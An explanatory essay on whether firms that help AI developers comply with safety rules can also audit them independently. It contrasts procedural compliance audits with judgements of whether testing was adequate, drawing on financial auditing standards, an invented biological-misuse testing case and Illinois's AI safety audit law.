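# Can AI safety compliance firms be independent auditors? Checking procedures versus judging whether testing was sufficient

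## Audits, evaluations and the firms that sell them

In an AI safety audit, an outside party examines how a company that builds AI models manages the dangers those models pose. The auditor reads internal records, interviews staff and sometimes tests the models, then writes a report for people who could not do the checking themselves. Investors have long relied in the same way on accounting firms such as PwC, which examine company books that the investors will never see and give an opinion on them. AI audits are newer, and Krywko observed in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that people were already relying on AI auditors as an outside check before anyone had settled what a rigorous audit consists of.

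Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Illinois is the first state to pass a law requiring large developers to have a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement starts in 2028, according to *Show Your Work* by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

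### The auditee, the auditor and the people who rely on the report

An audit involves three parties: the organisation being examined (the auditee, here an AI developer), the auditor, and the people who read the auditor's report and act on it. The audit is for these readers, although they usually have no contract with the auditor and pay none of its fee.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists customers, governments, the public, rival developers and companies that build products on a model among the readers of such reviews, along with people inside the company being reviewed. A board member, or an engineer on an unrelated project, may know little more than an outsider about whether the safety team followed the company's own rules. Rivals have an interest because some developers set the level of risk they will accept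 partly by what competitors have released, so a competitor's safety measures affect their own.

Most of these readers could not check the developer themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons. One is secrecy that even a critic of the companies might accept, since a developer that published in full how it thinks someone could use its model to make a weapon would be helping that person. But a reader who sees only a test score can't tell under what conditions the test was run, whether the result carries over to real use, or whether the company softened or dropped an unwelcome finding. A reader who did get the details would often need an expert to interpret them.

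A developer also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether its own model is safe enough to release while competing to release it. Brundage and colleagues describe the pressure this puts on safety teams to narrow what they examine or to sign off early. They refer to leaving the judgement with developers as companies "checking their own homework".

An auditor works around a company's secrecy by examining the confidential material and publishing only a conclusion, which readers accept in place of the evidence. The confidence that the conclusion gives is called assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the lower ones, where the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, to the highest, where the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice in AI at the lowest level and think the top two are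 not yet feasible.

How far readers should trust a report also depends on who controlled the work behind it. Brundage and colleagues note that when developers let outsiders see non-public information, they tend to use one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also note that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting work. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) treats independence as a matter of degree. A company assessing itself has the best access but the least independence. A credible outsider with no great stake in the result is more independent, and an examiner whose questions and findings nobody constrains is the most independent.

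Audits also have drawbacks, including some for safety. A reviewer who learns how a developer protects its models could leak or lose that information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A mistaken review can also leave everyone falsely reassured. But Homewood and colleagues also cite some evidence from other fields that people do their jobs better when they expect an audit, and that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. Such disclosures seem especially useful in a company where the safety team is under pressure to ship.

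### Developers, frameworks and criteria

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) defines the term by computing power. WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) explains that the act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, reached $500 million in the previous calendar year. Brundage and colleagues instead define a frontier system by performance, as one no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Computing power is probably easier to establish from a company's records, but performance is closer to what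 people worry about. A company that found a way to train a nearly state-of-the-art model with much less computing power would meet the performance definition and might escape the Californian one.

A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Every framework in METR's first comparison, in 2024, relied on capability thresholds. A capability threshold is an ability that a model might gain, such as helping a person develop a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and the developer commits to testing whether its models are getting close to it. The framework that Anthropic published for the Californian law covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear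 threats; sabotage by the AI itself; and loss of human control over it. It also sets out how the company protects model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, from theft.

These documents began as voluntary promises. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework, and METR notes that the commitments in it are legally binding. A company may now have to prove it kept commitments that its policy team originally wrote to show good intentions.

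An audit needs criteria, meaning the standards or commitments against which the auditor measures the developer. These can come from the developer's own framework, a statute or an industry standard. The choice matters because a developer that promised little can easily pass an audit against its own promises.

### Compliance audits and adequacy evaluations

A compliance audit is an outside check of whether an organisation followed its stated procedures or legal requirements. The auditor takes these criteria as given. An adequacy evaluation is an expert judgement of whether the tests and safeguards were sufficient to support the developer's safety conclusion, and the expert may also question the criteria. In this field, an evaluator is a person or organisation that tests AI models or judges such tests.

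Homewood and colleagues make the same distinction. They call compliance checks "reviews" when a company volunteers for them, and mostly reserve "audit" for checks of legal compliance, which tend to be more formal and give more assurance. Bogen likewise lists the adequacy of safeguards and conformity with a defined requirement as separate goals, and complains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably.

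Bogen's best example is red teaming, in which testers attack a system to make it misbehave. A company that wants to discover harms nobody has thought of needs a wide range of testers with few restrictions. It may instead want to know whether a particular safeguard holds, which calls for specialists following a fixed protocol. A reader told only that the company "carried out red teaming" can't tell which of these happened, or whether the testers suited the purpose.

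"Audit" is also ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues use it to mean both *verification*, which is confirming that a specific claim is true, and *evaluation* of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. But another firm could just check dates and signatures against a checklist and call that an audit too. A customer who hears only that a developer passed could not tell which kind of audit it was.

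Compliance audits and adequacy evaluations require people with different skills. A compliance auditor spends much of the time on logs, approvals and interviews, and has to notice when a record is missing or somebody wrote it up afterwards. An adequacy evaluator has to know how models behave under test and, for a biological risk, some biology. A company can also pass one check and fail the other. It may carry out a weak test exactly as it promised, or run an excellent test and forget to have the result approved.

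### What a compliance firm sells

An AI safety compliance firm helps AI developers meet safety rules for a fee. The work takes several forms, and not all the firms that do it use the label.

Firms often sell drafting and preparation for certification together. The Trust Builders, a small firm, describes such a package in *AIUC-1, independent AI agent certification*. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. The firm compares the client's practices with the standard and plans how to close the gaps. It then sets up policies, controls and a system for collecting evidence, with an AI drafting and human experts reviewing. It also offers to attend the audit interviews with the client. The service is for companies that deploy agents, but a frontier developer could buy the same kind of help with its safety framework and the underlying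 test procedures.

Testing models is a separate business from auditing. Apollo Research (2026) evaluates models for frontier companies and does joint research with them. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A separate team would build products for sale, beginning with software that monitors AI coding agents. Apollo presents this as a way to get safety research into use, and has reserved board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. Even so, the same organisation tests developers' models and hopes to sell monitoring tools to companies at the frontier of building or using agents.

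Record-keeping software is closer to compliance in the narrow sense. ObjectSecurity's FortiLayer logs tests, risk assessments and governance evidence in a secure audit trail, and the company markets it to developers subject to California's SB 53. *Turn AI compliance automation into downstream value* is a pitch to frontier developers from Deloitte, one of the four largest accounting firms. It recommends standardised documents, continuous monitoring of models and "audit-ready evidence", partly because SB 53 and a similar New York act require developers to report certain warning events quickly, before anyone has come to harm.

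None of this is improper. A developer with a new legal duty and no experience of meeting it has good reason to buy help, and good records make any later audit easier. But the people who know enough to help are often the people who know enough to audit. Homewood and colleagues include both Deloitte and Apollo Research in their examples of who could review a developer's compliance with its framework. The same organisation could plausibly do both kinds of work, though that does not mean either of these two has reviewed its own work for a client.

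### An invented case

Suppose a frontier developer has published a safety framework with a section on biological misuse, the use of a model to help make or spread a dangerous pathogen. The company promises to test the model before each release with 300 prompts (requests worded as a user would type them) that ask for this kind of help, and to have its safety officer sign off on the release. It also promises not to release the model if more than 1% of its answers are harmful.

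The developer hires a compliance firm, which writes the procedure for the test and then runs it. Of the 300 answers, 2 are harmful, or about 0.7%. The developer releases the model and some months later needs an auditor. The compliance firm offers to do the job. A hospital considering the model and an insurer that may have to cover the hospital will read the report.

The framework supplies the criteria for judging whether the developer kept its promise. The evidence, if it exists, is in the company's files, which would show which tests the developer ran, on which version of the model, when, and whether the safety officer signed.

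The framework cannot show whether the test was good enough, because the 300 prompts and the 1% limit are part of what is in doubt. The hospital wants to know whether the model would help somebody dangerous, and it has only the developer's word that this test could have detected that.

Using the compliance firm as the auditor would save time and money because it already knows the model and the procedure. But the firm would be examining a procedure it wrote and results it produced, for a client that pays it for both. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discusses a similar case and argues that a firm's objectivity "deserves scrutiny" if it helped design the controls under review. Desai also objects that the White House accord does not define what independence requires. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in strict rules about who may provide it,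 though that does not make the objection wrong. A firm might be unfit to judge whether its own testing was sufficient but still fit to check whether the procedure was followed, such as whether the safety officer signed.

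## What a financial auditor checks

Financial auditors' own rulebooks mostly contradict the common claim that auditors only check whether a company followed its procedures. If the claim were true, an AI auditor who copied PwC would look for the safety officer's signature without judging whether the 300 prompts were enough.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies on US stock markets. Accountants in many other countries use standards written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), and some of those standards cover checks of things other than accounts.

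### The steps of an audit

A company that makes hospital beds and sells them on credit might report that customers owed it $1 million at the end of the year, spread over 1,000 unpaid invoices. By publishing that figure, its managers make several claims, which auditors call assertions. *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, groups these into five kinds. The sales behind the invoices have to be real (existence or occurrence), and the list has to include every unpaid sale (completeness). The amounts have to be right, with an allowance for hospitals that may not pay (valuation). The company must still own the debts and not have sold them, for example to a bank (rights and obligations). The managers also have to classify and describe the debts properly in the accounts (presentation and disclosure).

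The auditor judges these claims against accounting rules, which are the criteria of the audit. The rules cover, for example, when a company may count a sale and how it should allow for customers who won't pay. The bed maker did not write these rules and cannot relax them when business is bad.

The auditor looks for material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts, and isn't expected to find every error. For a single account, the auditor sets a "tolerable misstatement", which the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, defines as the most that could be wrong in that account without making the accounts as a whole materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. For the bed maker's unpaid invoices, it might be $50,000.

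The auditor then assesses risk by asking what could go wrong in each important account. A sales manager chasing a bonus might record January's deliveries as December sales, or a clerk might enter an invoice twice. To find weak points, auditors often follow one transaction from the customer's order to the final accounts and question the staff at each step. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard on auditing a company's internal controls, directs the most attention to the areas of highest risk. It also warns that a company's controls are usually worse at stopping fraud than honest error. Auditors can have the same weakness. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* (2022), the SEC, the US markets regulator, cautioned them against concentrating on error and overlooking signs of fraud.

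A control is a step a company takes to prevent or catch mistakes. At the bed maker, a second employee might compare every invoice with a delivery note before anyone enters it in the books. If the auditor's tests show that this control works, the auditor needs fewer direct tests of the $1 million.

Some direct tests are nearly always needed, though. The auditor can write to the hospitals and ask what they owe, recalculate the totals, read the contracts, or compare the unpaid invoices with the number of beds that left the factory. The test has to suit the claim. As the PCAOB points out, asking customers to confirm the debts on the list cannot reveal debts that are missing from it. To find those, the auditor has to start from records such as the shipping documents and look for the matching invoices. Even an auditor who examines every item can miss an error by using the wrong procedure or failing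 to recognise a false document.

Suppose that the auditor checks every twentieth invoice, 50 in all, and finds that they overstate what customers owe by $3,000. Because the sample is a twentieth of the list, the best estimate of the overstatement in the whole list is 20 × $3,000, or $60,000, which is over a $50,000 limit. Christensen, Elder and Glover surveyed the four largest accounting firms and two others for *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies* (2015). An expert at one of the firms reported that teams sometimes fail to make this projection because the error in the sample is small.

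At the end of the audit, the auditor gives an opinion, with "reasonable assurance", on whether the accounts fairly present the company's position under the accounting rules. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, an auditor obtains this assurance by reducing the risk of a wrong opinion to an appropriately low level. The auditor has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

### The audit risk model

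Auditors often reason about that remaining risk with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor approves accounts containing an undetected material misstatement. Inherent risk is the chance that such a misstatement arises if the company has no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent it or catch it in time, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it.

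Suppose that the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%. To be cautious, the auditor sets inherent risk at its maximum, 1.0, which amounts to assuming that something will go wrong. The auditor judges that the company's controls would catch a material misstatement about half the time, so control risk is 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most

0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 0.5) = 0.10, or 10%.

If the auditor did not trust the controls at all, detection risk would have to fall to 5%, which would require more or better testing. Detection risk could rise to 50% if the controls missed only a tenth of misstatements.

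The PCAOB also splits detection risk into the chance that broad comparisons, such as sales against deliveries, miss a misstatement and the chance that tests of individual items miss it. If the comparisons would miss half of the misstatements, the auditor can accept tests of individual items that miss 20%, because 0.5 × 0.2 gives the same 10% detection risk.

The formula is less precise than it looks, because the numbers that go into it are judgements. The PCAOB offers it as a planning aid that some auditors find useful. It assumes that the risk of an auditor picking the wrong test or misreading the evidence is negligible. Multiplying the risks also assumes that they are independent, which is doubtful in cases of fraud, because a manager who can get around the controls may also be able to forge the documents that the auditor will inspect.

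An AI auditor could write the same equation for a dangerous ability in a model, but estimating detection risk would be difficult. The auditor would need to know how often the available tests miss such an ability in models that have it.

### How many items to check

The arithmetic is firmer when an auditor wants to know how often employees skipped a control. If they skipped it 5% of the time, a randomly chosen invoice would have a 95% chance of showing that they carried it out. The chance that 59 invoices would all show this is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if the auditor checks 59 invoices and finds no lapse, that result would have occurred less than one time in twenty if the true rate were 5% or higher. Auditors express this as 95% confidence that the rate of lapses is below 5%. With 58 invoices the chance is 5.1%, so 58 is slightly too few to support that claim.

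If an auditor finds no lapses in a sample of 60, the size the PCAOB uses in its own example, the auditor may accept that the true lapse rate is under 5%. One lapse weakens that conclusion a good deal, and with two or more, the auditor may decide that the risk of being wrong is too high. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would contain one lapse or none about 19% of the time, and two or fewer about 42% of the time.

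Large firms differ in how much they check. Christensen and colleagues found that the firms' usual settings lead to samples of 22 to 59 items per control. A sample of 22 corresponds to 90% confidence that the rate of lapses is below 10%. Firms also respond differently to a lapse. Two said that a team could double the sample and accept the control if it found no more lapses. Another said that its teams usually increase their direct tests of the accounts instead, because a larger sample would probably reveal more lapses.

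A frontier developer may release only a few models in a year, so an auditor can read every release approval instead of sampling. Financial auditors' sampling calculations apply well to controls that run thousands of times, such as a filter on users' requests or a log of who opened the model weights.

But a perfect record shows only that people followed the procedure. Finding all sixty required signatures provides no assurance if requiring a signature would not have prevented any problems.

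### Design effectiveness and operating effectiveness

The PCAOB requires auditors of internal control to test both the design effectiveness and the operating effectiveness of controls. A control is designed effectively if it would achieve its purpose when carried out as described by competent people with the necessary authority. It operates effectively if such people did carry it out that way.

The bed maker's control could fail because of its design. If the salesperson who writes the invoice also writes the delivery note, the two will match even when there was no sale. The second employee could compare them as required all year and catch no fake sales. An auditor who checked only whether the comparison took place would find nothing wrong.

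To test whether a control works in practice, auditors can ask the staff, watch them work, inspect the documents or carry out the control again themselves. The PCAOB lists these methods from weakest evidence to strongest, and says that asking alone is not enough. Watching can mislead, because people may work differently with an auditor in the room.

A control can have some lapses and still count as effective. A company can also fail the audit of its controls even if its accounts contain no material error. Under the PCAOB's rules, how serious a weakness is depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a misstatement and on how large that misstatement could be, not on whether one has occurred. This seems a good rule for AI safety too, because the purpose is to find weaknesses before they cause harm.

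In the invented case, the control is the biological test together with the safety officer's signature. An auditor can check its operating effectiveness from logs and dates. Its design effectiveness depends on whether that test, run exactly as written, would stop the release of a model that could help somebody make a pathogen. An accountant who knows how people fake invoices can use that knowledge to judge the design of the invoice control, but not the design of the biological test. An AI audit that covers design effectiveness therefore includes at least part of an adequacy evaluation. A compliance firm that offers to audit "the controls" should have to specify whether it means both their design and their operating effectiveness.

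### Estimates and specialists

Some figures in accounts are estimates. The bed maker has to guess how much of the $1 million it will never collect. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* gives the auditor three ways to test a figure like this, alone or in combination:

- test the process by which the company reached its estimate;
- produce an independent estimate and compare the two;
- look at what happened afterwards, such as which hospitals paid.

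An auditor testing the company's process has to evaluate the method, the data and the assumptions, as PCAOB staff reminded firms in *Audit Focus* (2025). Confirming that the company followed its usual method is not enough. If the company assumes that 1% of its customers will default when 4% did last year, the auditor has to ask why.

Some estimates need knowledge that accountants lack. For example, a company with a pension scheme may use an actuary to calculate what it owes future pensioners. The PCAOB requires the auditor to assess the specialist's qualifications and whether the company can influence the findings, for example because it employs the specialist. The auditor then tests the company data that the specialist used and evaluates the assumptions and methods. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence when the company has more influence over the specialist.

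In the invented case, the compliance firm's position is much like the actuary's. An auditor who followed the accountants' rules would examine the firm's data, assumptions and methods before relying on its result. For audits of internal control, the PCAOB also bars auditors from using the work of people with little objectivity, however competent they are.

Auditors also hire their own specialists. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information, requires the auditor to check that such an expert is competent and objective, understand enough of the expert's field, and evaluate whether the work is good enough to use. The partner who leads the job must also know enough about the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) has since amended its rules on outside experts, effective 15 December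 2026. An accounting firm could therefore hire a biologist to assess the 300 prompts, but a partner who could not follow the biologist's reasoning should not sign the report.

Financial auditors test whether a company's controls operate effectively. They also test the balances directly, and they can reject an estimate even if the company followed its own procedure exactly. The common claim that auditors only check procedures leaves out most of this other work. When the PCAOB replaced its general standard on auditors' responsibilities in 2024, it also clarified their duty to evaluate whether accounts are "presented fairly", according to an SEC notice.

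### Opinions and lists of findings

Accountants sell a service that matches the common claim, but they don't call it an audit. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the client and the accountant settle on a list of checks. The accountant carries them out and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) gives an example. The accountant lists all of a company's contracts worth more than $25,000 for a certain product. For each one, the accountant checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for it and whether the company paid the amount in the contract. The accountant reports the results, including any exceptions, but gives no opinion on whether the company buys things properly.

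In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the IAASB requires each procedure to be described specifically enough that two accountants who perform it should get equivalent results. "Compare", "inspect" and "recalculate" are usually acceptable. "Review cost allocations to determine if they are reasonable" probably is not, because people disagree about what is reasonable, and because "review" might suggest assurance that the accountant has not given. The report must state that the accountant takes no position on whether the procedures were appropriate, and that further procedures might have turned up other matters. The international ethics code for accountants does not require independence for this kind of work.

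The client must acknowledge that the procedures suit the purpose, and an accountant who knows they don't must decline the job. One warning sign is procedures that seem chosen to bias readers. According to the IAASB's *International Standard on Related Services (ISRS) 4400 (Revised)* page, regulators, funding bodies and creditors use these reports. They can be useful to readers who know which facts they need.

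Limited assurance falls between a list of findings and a full opinion. An accountant providing reasonable assurance gathers enough evidence to state an opinion outright, while one providing limited assurance does less work and reports whether anything came up that suggests a material misstatement. The IAASB still requires enough work for limited assurance to raise readers' confidence by a clearly more than trivial amount. These categories describe how much an accountant has done to support a conclusion, and they do not correspond exactly to the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits.

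For the invented developer, an agreed-upon procedures report might record that the log contained 300 prompts, that the tested version was the released version, and that the safety officer signed two days before the release, but it could not record that the test was adequate. The hospital might be disappointed by the report, but would find it hard to mistake for a judgement that the model is safe. A report on the same three checks titled "independent safety audit" would be much easier to misread.

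### Suitable criteria

Before giving assurance on something other than accounts, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions or its AI safety practices, an accountant must decide whether there are suitable criteria to judge it against. *ISAE 3000* requires the criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If they are not, and nobody can fix them, the accountant must decline to do the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. If the law does require it, the report may not claim to follow the standard.

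The developer's criterion was that no more than 1% of the answers to its 300 prompts should be harmful. This criterion is understandable, since anyone can follow it. The IAASB considers criteria reliable if different practitioners measuring the same thing would get reasonably consistent results. Whether this criterion is reliable depends on whether the developer defined "harmful" precisely enough for two biologists to grade an answer alike. Neutral criteria produce information free from bias, but here a company that wanted to release its model chose both the prompts and the limit. That doesn't prove bias, but an auditor would have to look into it.

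Relevance and completeness are harder. Relevant criteria produce information that helps readers decide, and complete criteria include everything that could reasonably be expected to change their decision. If the prompts are all single, direct requests, but a patient user could get the same help by asking in small steps, the test omits something the hospital would care about.

The IAASB presumes that criteria are suitable, unless there are signs to the contrary, if they are set by law, or if a recognised expert body issues them after an open process and they are relevant to what readers need. It's doubtful that a safety framework should get the same presumption just because California requires one, since the developer still decides much of what it commits to.

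Under *ISAE 3000*, when suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the accountant can still give assurance on that part, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the whole. Workable criteria exist for checking whether a developer ran the test its framework promised on the version it released, but there are currently few for judging whether the model is safe enough to release. An auditor could honestly give assurance on the first claim, as long as the report was clear enough that readers would not mistake it for assurance on the second.

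### Records that lead outside the company

Financial auditors also benefit from being able to check many of a company's records against someone else's. The bed maker's invoice names a hospital, which has its own record of what it bought, and the bank has a record of how much money is in the account. Writing to the supposed customer can therefore expose an invented sale. The PCAOB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside the company alone, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than second-hand.

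Much of the evidence about an AI model can't be checked against outside records, because the developer, or a firm it pays, writes the prompts, runs the test and keeps the log. An auditor can check some facts externally, since the release date is public and an outside tester should have its own copy of its results. But no outside party, like the hospital, can confirm whether the model really has the dangerous ability.

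An auditor can draw 59 invoices at random from a complete list, and the result applies to the whole list. Nobody has a complete list of the requests that dangerous people might make of a model, so 300 prompts that somebody thought up are not a random sample of those requests. A low rate of harmful answers to the prompts therefore does not carry over in the same way, and adding more prompts of this kind would not change that.

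Accounting estimates are probably the closest parallel to a safety conclusion, since both concern something that no document records. But a company that sells beds to hospitals will know within months which hospitals have paid, while an AI developer may go years without learning whether its model could have helped with an attack, because nobody capable happened to try. The developer's auditor can still examine its process and produce an independent estimate. To produce that estimate, the auditor would have to test the model or hire somebody who can.

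## Whether stated procedures were followed

A compliance auditor can often check whether a developer followed its stated procedures without running new tests on a model. Homewood and colleagues proposed outside reviews of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. Anthropic and the Abu Dhabi company G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to have a similar review every year.

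### What the reviewer looks at

Homewood and colleagues sort a reviewer's possible sources into four tiers. The table shows what a reviewer in the invented case might learn from each tier about the 300-prompt test and the safety officer's approval of the release.

| Tier | Examples | What a reviewer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, public statements | The company has a safety officer with authority over releases |
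| Procedural | Process documents, internal reports, approval emails | The officer approved this release, and when |
| Operational | Staff interviews, message threads, watching a task from start to finish | Whether the officer read the results before signing |
| Technical | Test results, system logs, access to the model | Whether the 300 prompts ran on the version the company released |

Structural documents take little effort to review and reveal few secrets. But an organisation chart would look the same if the safety officer stopped reading test results. Homewood and colleagues offer a review of structural documents alone as a "minimalist" option for companies that care more about secrecy than about confident findings. An outsider could probably conclude little from such a review beyond the fact that the company has the right committees.

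Giving reviewers deeper access brings more risk. Homewood and colleagues describe an Amazon Web Services insider who noticed a faulty setting during a compliance review of cloud security and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. They suggest precautions that other sensitive industries use, such as logging which files a reviewer opens and keeping some documents in a supervised room.

Employees may hold back in interviews because they fear retaliation, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, or because everyone at the company gains when a model ships. They may also move awkward conversations to channels that leave no record. But there is evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers things they have kept from their managers. How candid employees are probably depends on whether they believe the interview is confidential.

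Staff who know that the reviewer comes every January can follow procedures more carefully that month. Reviewing before each release instead would prompt that extra care when the risk is highest, but companies are likely to resist a check that could delay a launch.

### Turning a promise into something to check

The simplest way to grade compliance is to mark each promise in the framework as kept, partly kept or broken. This takes little work, and outsiders can follow the result. But some promises take judgment to check. If a company promises to "solicit internal and external feedback" on a report about a model's abilities, the reviewer has to decide whether one email to one professor counts.

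The company, or a firm it hires, can instead break each promise into controls before the review begins. Homewood and colleagues give the example of a developer that wants its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, to stay accurate after release. They list five controls:

- two named employees monitor the safety case;
- the on-call engineer has a procedure for escalating incidents;
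- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- staff review the possible threats every quarter;
- staff meet to check the safety case after each release.

The reviewer picks controls at random and marks whether the company followed each one, yes or no. This is much easier than arguing about what "accurate" means. However, a company could pass every check even if its safety case was wrong from the start. Whoever writes the controls also decides much of what the reviewer can find, and a compliance firm may well write them.

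A maturity framework grades how well developed a process is, usually on five levels. For example, a company might promise to forecast when models will reach dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, it does little or no forecasting. At the third level, often the target, it forecasts consistently and managers use the forecasts in their decisions. At the fourth, it also tracks how accurate the forecasts were. Tracking accuracy begins to measure whether the process works, so a maturity framework comes closer to judging adequacy than a list of yes-or-no controls does. Homewood and colleagues think maturity frameworks probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, and the frameworks are expensive to build.

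### What Illinois requires

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. They apply to large frontier developers, which the Act defines by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California. A company that crosses the thresholds after the start date has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

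The Act is about "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

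Section 10 of the Act requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework on ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, protects model weights and responds to incidents. The auditor examines compliance with "the requirements of this Section", so the required audit does not directly cover the duties to report incidents to the state and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor could still examine incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer responds to them and the developer must follow its framework. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describe the audit's scope more broadly, as compliance with the Act as a whole.

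The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. It may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor's report must contain seven things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and any recommendations for improving compliance;
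- a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including how it appoints and empowers the senior staff responsible;
- the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
- the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results.

The Act does not define "substantially" or "material". Financial auditors set a dollar amount above which errors matter, but an auditor in Illinois will have no such figure when deciding whether a developer that skipped one of forty promised tests has substantially complied.

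Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a short summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions and may remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact it on the same grounds. The Act doesn't specify who writes the summary. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write it, to reduce bias.

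Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the Act if it skips the audit or fails to comply with its own framework. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, so most developers will probably worry more about a published finding against them than the fine. Cooley warns that audit findings could also become evidence in lawsuits. The Act does not require a developer to follow the auditor's recommendations or to hold back a model until it passes.

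### Whether the Illinois auditor judges adequacy

One of the ten topics is how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. This leaves the developer to judge whether the mitigations are adequate. If the developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review the mitigations before each release, the auditor can check whether the committee met and reviewed them, but this wording does not require the auditor to decide whether the committee was right.

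The "detailed assessment" of internal controls is harder to interpret, because the Illinois General Assembly left the term undefined. On a narrow reading, it covers the arrangements that make people follow the rules. Latham & Watkins expect auditors to ask whether the company has clear lines of accountability and whether the responsible staff have enough authority and resources. Levi and colleagues likewise describe an assessment of "internal controls for compliance". The rest of the audit report fits this reading, since the recommendations the Act mentions are about ensuring compliance, not making models safer. In the Daily Herald's *Illinois is showing the nation how to govern AI*, Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, similarly describes the audits as a way to verify that companies comply with the law.

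On a broader reading, the auditor also has to ask whether the safeguards work. Cooley says AI audits involve judging model safety and verifying the "actual effectiveness" of safeguards. Cooley doesn't tie this to a particular clause, but the Act's text offers some support. The Act defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks" and requires audits to follow generally accepted auditing standards. Financial auditors who examine internal controls test the controls' design as well as their operation. An auditor who tests the design of a control meant to reduce catastrophic risk has to ask whether it would do that.

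Another clause lets developers comply with a federal law instead if that law includes independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks", with requirements at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. This suggests that legislators thought the Illinois audit covered the risk assessments themselves, but it could also mean only that an auditor checks whether the developer carried them out.

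Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer announces that its tests show its model can't help anyone make a pathogen. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section might have to decide whether that claim was misleading, which depends on what the tests could detect. The Act exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor would not have to prove the claim true. But deciding whether it was reasonable would still take some of the expertise needed to judge whether testing was sufficient.

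The narrow reading seems to fit the text as a whole better, but it still involves some judgement about design. If the head of sales can overrule a safety officer, that officer has not been "empowered" in any useful sense, and an auditor should report this even if every signature is in place. An auditor can notice this without knowing any biology. Judging the 300 prompts would require that knowledge, but an auditor who took the narrow reading would not have to judge them.

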